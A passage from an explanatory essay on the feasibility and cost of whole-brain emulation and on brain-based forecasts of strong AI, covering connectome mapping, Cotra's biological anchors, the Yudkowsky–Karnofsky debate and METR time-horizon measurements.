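Other groups are trying to make the images easier to trace. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells to as much as 20 times its original size, so that they can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies make visible. If a neuron's trace breaks off, software can look for the same combination further on.

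Schons thinks researchers using all three methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the Wellcome figures better.

For a human brain, he multiplies by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 3,000 times the volume. Imaging costs depend mainly on volume, so his multiplier may be too low. Even $100 billion would be a little over a dollar per neuron, about a hundred times the target for a billion-dollar project.

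The data would also be hard to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would require 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). The best compression they report, a factor of 128, would reduce this to roughly 16 to 22 million terabytes.

The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map of the mouse brain by 2033.

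Complete maps still exist only for small animals. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, which contain 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years and that researchers hope costs will now fall as they did for genome sequencing. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

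Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly connectome, is now working on a $19 million effort to give more biologists access to connectome technology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). He wants to run smaller projects that compare samples rather than make another record-breaking brain map.

### Why the wiring does not fix the settings

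A finished map would show which neurons connect, but a model also needs parameters for how strongly each synapse acts, how easily each neuron fires and how quickly it recovers. Schons gives 100 to 10,000 parameters for a simple model neuron with its synapses. At 10,000 per neuron, a mouse brain needs 7 × 10^11 parameters and a human brain nearly 10^15.

Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells clearly, but they reveal little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels lie along a dendrite. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can behave differently if their receptors or ion channels differ.

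Recordings of brain activity help, but passive recording often can't determine the strength of each synapse. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together. If their synapses have strengths a and b, each joint firing raises C's voltage by a + b. A measured rise of 1 millivolt fits both a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. These values give different voltages only when one neuron fires without the other.

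Experimenters can make that happen with optogenetics, genetically altering neurons so that light switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to do this systematically and build what they call an effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. The wiring diagram would help them choose which neurons to test. This is feasible in a worm or a young fish, whose brains have far fewer neurons and let light through.

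### Why nobody has recorded a whole brain

Ideally, researchers would fit and test a spiking model using recordings of every spike from every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard, nobody has recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any animal, even if the recording doesn't have to distinguish individual spikes. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons.

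Each method of recording neurons' activity has an important limitation. Calcium imaging uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active, and can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But the glow changes slowly and microscopes usually capture 1 to 30 images a second, so several spikes can blur into one signal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but they reach only hundreds or thousands of neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. Voltage imaging can show individual spikes in tens of thousands of neurons, but only for short periods.

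Light also scatters in tissue, so optical methods work only near the surface of a large brain. Small animals cause other problems, such as a worm's body bending as it crawls.

The method for turning computing requirements into dates also works for recording neural activity. Schons assumes that 200 measurements per neuron per second would be enough, or 1.4 × 10^10 a second for a mouse and 1.7 × 10^13 for a human. In the 1980s, researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, for a total of 1,000 measurements a second. They can now record a million cells 20 times a second, for a total of 2 × 10^7. Schons calls this a thousandfold improvement, but his figures give a 20,000-fold improvement, which is a rate of about tenfold every nine years.

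At that rate, recording would meet the requirement for a mouse around 2050 and for a human around 2080. These dates are probably too early, because the trend combines measurements from whichever neurons are easiest to reach. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

They therefore propose to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, then apply what they learn to large brains, whose wiring researchers can map but whose activity they can't fully record. One zebrafish project that combines wiring and activity from the same fish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its proofreading is not finished. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it fails, a complete human connectome would still leave most of the model's settings unknown.

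### A model with all three requirements

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined computing, scanning and neuroscience in one forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these steps:

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and look up its computing requirement in the 2008 roadmap.
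2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely.
3. Draw a future path for the price of computing, and find when the budget covers the requirement.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 for the start of serious work on scanning.
5. Draw the time that scanning then takes, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of ten years.
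6. Draw the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready. If computing is ready in 2060, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, for example, emulation arrives in 2060. Having scanning ready ten years earlier would not change the date.

Sandberg modelled the price of computing by fitting S-shaped curves, in which growth eventually levels off, to random resamples of historical data. He also tried a second data set and a version with exponential growth that never stops.

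| Computing trend | Never reaches the requirement | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | Last to be ready: computing / scanning / neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 20% | 2053 to 2080 | 2064 | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2047 to 2074 | 2059 | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Pure exponential | None | 2101 to 2129 | 2115 | Mostly computing |

The dates include only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In the main version, the median date is 2064, but computing power never becomes sufficient in a fifth of scenarios, so the overall chance of emulation by then is about 40%. With the Nordhaus data, the median is earlier, at 2059, but about half the scenarios fail, so the chance by that date is roughly 25%.

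The exponential version gives later dates because it follows the average growth over the whole historical record, while the S-curves give more weight to the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve moves the median date by half a century, which is more than the interquartile range of any one version. In the main version, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

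In the early scenarios, scanning or neuroscience is usually the last requirement to be met, because these scenarios tend to need less computing power or to have a large budget or fast hardware progress. Computing is more often last in the late scenarios, including those where the price of computing falls barely far enough before levelling off.

How much warning people would get depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing, researchers would probably emulate smaller animals first, and anyone could follow the price of the computing power still needed. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already much faster than necessary. In the most extreme tenth of the scenarios where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million could buy enough computing power to run about 10^16 emulations as soon as the first one worked.

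Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses and recommends taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt". Later evidence suggests that he was too optimistic about scanning. His budget of up to $1 billion covers only computing, and the model does not limit the cost of a scan. He allows ten years for scanning a human brain, which is less than the Wellcome Trust's upper estimate for a mouse. If a first human map costs $100 billion, scanning may be the last requirement to be met in far more than 8% of scenarios.

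### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In a recent forecast, Schons thinks that an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that the costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten more years, and the human one could take 20 to 50 more, until as late as the late 2090s.

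His budget for a human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he estimates the first human map would cost at today's equipment prices. The late-2040s date therefore depends on mapping becoming several times cheaper, and also on solving the fitting problem.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and said a human emulation is probably a few decades away. It also expects that scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules. The forecast draws on the 2025 survey, which Schons led and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote, so it is not independent.

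All of these dates are for emulating a generic human brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. Emulating a particular person would require a complete scan of that person's brain and a way to fit the model without recordings of most of the brain's neurons.

The start-up Eon Systems has a much faster schedule. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company published code for a brain model based on the 2024 work by Shiu and colleagues, but had not released the new part, the connection to the body. The two-year plan is hard to believe, because even Schons's optimistic estimate allows five years to map a mouse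 brain.

Stanford researchers want to build a digital twin of the human brain and train it on data they plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article also notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Such a model could simulate the brain well without being an emulation of it.

### Whether AI could speed up the work

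The AI system PATHFINDER has already removed nearly 99% of the human proofreading. AI could also help to design experiments, write faster simulation software and find patterns that link a neuron's molecules to its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest amount of skilled AI labour could greatly expand the field.

Schons nevertheless doubts that AI would shorten his timeline much. The work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry and physics. If half of a 20-year project were laboratory work that AI could not speed up, the project would take at least ten years, however fast AI did the rest.

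The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain is twenty microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, so it would need 300,000 microscope-years, or 30 years with 10,000 microscopes. Better instruments could greatly reduce this, and AI might help invent them, but somebody would still have to build them and prepare more than a litre of tissue.

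Tests of learning and memory also take time. Researchers need a month of observations from real mice to check whether an emulated mouse changes over a month as a real one does, even if a fast computer can run the emulated month in less time. If the model is wrong, they may need to measure something they missed and run the test again.

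## What the estimates imply for the arrival of strong AI

Few forecasters expect strong AI, a machine that can do the full range of human mental work, to come from a brain scan. Many have still used the brain to estimate when strong AI will arrive, because the brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. Early forecasters who did this assumed that strong AI would arrive around when computers became as fast as a brain.

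### Dates based on the speed of a brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted strong AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to perform 10^13 operations a second. Strong AI had not arrived by 2010, although supercomputers were faster than he expected. The Earth Simulator ran at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2004, and Roadrunner reached 10^15 in 2008, a hundred times what Moravec thought necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with past forecasters, says that supercomputers reached 10^13 in 2008, which is at least four years too late.

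The imaginary Moravec defends his date by pointing out that even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move it by only ten years, to 2000 or 2020. But by 2020 the fastest supercomputer was about 40,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain. Strong AI also required a program that no one had written, and correcting the speed estimate would not have produced it.

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that by 2023 a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second, enough in his view to match a human brain. At 2023 prices for an H100, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 600 times less than he predicted. A buyer with $600,000 could have bought the predicted computing power, but would still have needed a trained model to run on it.

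### Cotra's anchors

Cotra tried to avoid this mistake by estimating the computation needed to train a model, not just to run it. Her 2020 forecast is for transformative AI, which she describes as raising world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year.

She did not know which comparison with biology was the right one, so she used six and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
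|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
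| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra added about three orders of magnitude because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also inherit some knowledge of faces, language and physics that a model has to learn.

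She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already, or at least made a lot of money trying. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28.

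The neural-network anchors account for most of the weight. They assume a model that runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, with roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters. Trends in existing networks then suggest how many data points it would need:

training FLOP = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per data point × number of data points.

The "effective horizon" is how many seconds of experience, at human speed, make up one data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. With 10^14 data points, the calculation gives 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of one second, about 10^35 for a day and 3 × 10^37 for a year. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

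The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but with far fewer parameters to train, about 7.5 × 10^8. She doubted it because mice have genomes of about the same size. If it were right, training a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games as quickly as people do might take

10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5 × 10^8 data points = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

She put the cost at about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and had not succeeded.

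### How the anchors become dates

A training run becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* describes a spending path that starts at $1 billion for the largest run in 2025, doubles every two years until 2040, and eventually levels off at 1% of the largest national economy. That implies about $180 billion in 2040. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result roughly every two to three years, up to a limit. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, the limit was about two orders of magnitude by 2100.

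The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the total probability it assigns to computing requirements that are affordable by then. The 10% it assigns to "none of these" does not become affordable this century.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarises her 2020 result as a roughly 15% probability of strong AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her estimates for 2036 as 2% with conservative assumptions, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive assumptions. By 2022 her own median had moved to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

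Someone can accept the model's inputs without accepting the dates it produces. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated future computing prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that putting their estimates into Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Most of them evidently thought that something other than computing power would hold AI back, or did not believe her estimates of how much computing power it would need.

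### How far training runs have come

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. DeepSeek-R1's base model had already used about three lifetimes' worth. The raw lifetime figure was therefore not enough for transformative AI with the methods of the time. The 2025 run does not rule out Cotra's adjusted version, whose median is 20 times larger.

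The hardware for a much larger run now exists. If Colossus 2 ran at 40% of its nominal peak for 100 days, it would perform

1.5 × 10^21 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The 2025 record is about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach it in about 20 years, around 2046. Starting from the possible Colossus 2 run gives nearly the same date. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data and projections, reaching the anchor would take about 26 years.

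Neither rate could plausibly last that long. If an H100 costs $30,000 and works for four years at 40% of its peak, a dollar buys about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. At that price, the 2025 record would cost roughly $300 million in chips, and 10^41 FLOP would cost 6 × 10^22 dollars. Computing per dollar grew about tenfold every 6.2 years between Roadrunner and Frontier. Twenty more years at that rate would reduce the cost of 10^41 FLOP to about 3.5 × 10^19 dollars, still hundreds of thousands of times the world's annual output.

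Energy is just as serious a problem. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so performing 10^41 FLOP at peak speed would take 7 × 10^28 joules. That is more energy than the Earth absorbs in 17,000 years. Chips would have to become enormously more efficient before a computation this large was practical.

Growth has been fast because companies have been spending much more each year, and it must slow when they can no longer do so. If the budget were fixed at 1% of the American economy, about $300 billion, and hardware kept improving at the same rate, 10^41 FLOP would become affordable in about 70 years, in the mid-2090s rather than the 2040s. Better algorithms could bring the date forward by reducing the computation needed.

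### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

If 10^41 FLOP is certainly enough, then strong AI should be possible by the time that much computation is affordable, whatever method people end up using. This reasoning needs several assumptions:

- The total covers everything a computer would have to simulate, including bodies and surroundings.
- About 10^4 FLOP/s is enough to reproduce what matters in a worm's nervous system.
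- Evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from the first neurons to people.
- The computer's search method gets at least as much out of each FLOP as natural selection did.
- Somebody can provide a suitable environment and a test that rewards general intelligence.

Gradient descent makes the assumption about search methods fairly plausible, though Cotra notes that it could get stuck on poor designs. The assumption about environments is harder to defend. Her 90% probability that as much computation as the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough applies only if researchers have the data and environments they need.

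Errors in the total could also delay the date considerably. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a correction for evolutionary luck of up to six orders of magnitude. Computing power would grow by that much in less than nine years at fivefold growth a year, but would take 37 years once spending has levelled off and only hardware is improving.

The evolution anchor is therefore better treated as a generous estimate than as a proven limit. It is good evidence that enough computing power for strong AI will exist eventually, but poor evidence that it will exist by any particular date.

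### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to predict the arrival of strong AI from these estimates. In his view, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available hardware follows a trend anyone can graph. The brain shows how much computing power evolution's design uses, and a different design could use far more or far less.

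Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

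This is a strong objection to Moravec's forecast, which went straight from the speed of a brain to a date. It is weaker against the neural-network anchors, which take the size of the model from biology but estimate the computation needed for training from measurements of real networks. If the brain is a poor guide to size, though, the error affects the result twice, because a larger model also needs more data. A tenfold error in the model's speed changes the training requirement by a factor of about a hundred.

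Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high, because researchers keep finding ways to build AI with less computing power. He thought Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was much too small. It implied that researchers in 2006 could have matched the best AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power it used, which he found impossible to believe.

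Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the median in Cotra's 2020 report because it fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. But Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were each about 22 years ahead, so the rule does not describe Yudkowsky's own examples well. In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would transform the world by 2020.

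In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. He wrote that AI would almost certainly not come from one giant run of trial and error, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He thought the method was still useful for ruling out extreme views. It suggested that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100.

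Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that the 2020 report had already considered other routes to AI. If one route becomes affordable in a given year, somebody may take it then or find a cheaper one sooner, so the estimate is a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date. Karnofsky also defends Moravec's 1988 forecast that strong AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, which looks good beside the common view at the time that it was nowhere near. That is a low standard, but it is fair to judge forecasts against what other people believed when they were made.

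Karnofsky's reply answers the objection that AI might use a method that needs less computing power, because such a method would only make AI arrive sooner. But the reply depends on the method that needs more computing power working at all, and Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about that. Yudkowsky expected a brain-sized version of the GPT design, trained in the same way, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades to improve it.

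Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-3 using large neural networks and gradient descent, which favours Karnofsky's view. Nobody has run the exact test, because developers also changed the training and let models reason for longer before answering. Later work has also supported Yudkowsky's general point about methods that need less computing power. One possible saving he mentioned was mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network at a time. He did not expect much from them, but DeepSeek-R1 is a model of this kind.

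### What the forecast got wrong

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten uses Crox's results to explain why the original forecast now looks too late.

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close to what happened. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured improvement was about threefold. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The faster improvement in algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude.

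The error came from the part of the model that Cotra had studied least, as she said at the time. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. Even the original rate would have been too low, since methods seem to improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones. Her limit of two orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100 was also too strict for the short-horizon anchor, if the measured rate of threefold a year applies to it. At that rate, algorithms would reach the limit in a little over four years.

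After six years of threefold annual progress, each FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 730 did in 2020. With this correction, the possible Colossus 2 run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, within a factor of three of the short-horizon median. The table shows when runs would reach each requirement if effective computing power kept growing 10.7-fold a year from late 2026. Its costs use the same chip prices as before.

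| Requirement with 2020 methods | Year reached | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP (short horizon) | 2027 | $4 billion |
| 10^35 FLOP (horizon of a day) | 2031 | $150 billion |
| 10^38 FLOP (long horizon) | 2034 | $2 trillion |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | 2037 | $30 trillion |

The later dates are not realistic forecasts. A $30 trillion run would cost as much as the American economy produces in a year, and nobody knows whether algorithms can improve threefold a year for another decade. But the first two rows show that changing one input can move the arrival of strong AI from mid-century to around 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put the measured rates into Davidson's model.

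Astral Codex Ten treats the match between that date and current opinion as a sign that the method was sound. The match is weak evidence, because strong AI has not arrived and current opinion could be wrong. The rerun also uses Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up its own development, so the better inputs moved the median from 2043, not 2053.

A better analysis in 2020 might have given more warning. According to the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. A range of rates would have made early dates look much more likely.

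### Forecasts from measured progress

Forecasters now have more direct evidence than comparisons with biology. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

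Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, thought AI might begin to improve itself seriously once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If that means 120 to 520 working hours, the model METR tested in March 2026, which could handle 16-hour tasks, was three to five doublings short. METR's figures in January 2026 gave a doubling time of about six and a half months since 2019. More recent measurements, such as the UK AI Security Institute's in May, are nearer four months. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach this range during 2027 at the faster rate, and between late 2027 and the end of 2028 at the slower one.

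These dates are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software tasks may also still be unable to do a research job. Projects that last months involve setting goals and working with other people, which are hard to test automatically.

Other forecasters in 2026 expected strong AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that strong AI arrives before 2100. Those dates are close to Cotra's original median. The survey suggests that late dates are more common than Astral Codex Ten indicates, which describes current opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods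 to fail.

### What current systems confirm and undercut

Cotra expected models trained with short horizons to do useful work, including customer service and programming, long before transformative AI. That prediction has held up well, especially for programming. Her framework also assumed that more computation would keep making neural networks more capable, and it has.

METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training. This difference undermines Astral Codex Ten's argument that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and is still not strong AI. A model can learn mostly from predicting the next word and then complete a task that takes a person hours. Such success is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, or at least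 against the need for years of experience per data point.

Current systems cast doubt on her assumption about size. She wrote in 2020 that models of the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, which runs at about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, should be roughly as capable as a few mice, yet it can solve difficult mathematics problems. It uses less than a two-thousandth of the 10^16 FLOP/s that she assumed for a transformative model. If a model of that size could be transformative, the neural-network anchors would be too high by about six or seven orders of magnitude. No model of that size has been transformative so far, and the missing abilities may require a larger one.

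The lifetime anchor has done worst. At the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, DeepSeek-R1's base model trained on about 5,000 lifetimes of text, so these models still learn far less efficiently than people do.

Whether forecasts such as Cotra's prove right depends on what forecasters mean by strong AI, so people could disagree about the answer in 2050 even if they agreed about what AI had done. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet that standard and still not be transformative if laws, costs or a shortage of chips kept most businesses from using it. One that automated only AI research would not meet it, but might transform the economy sooner.
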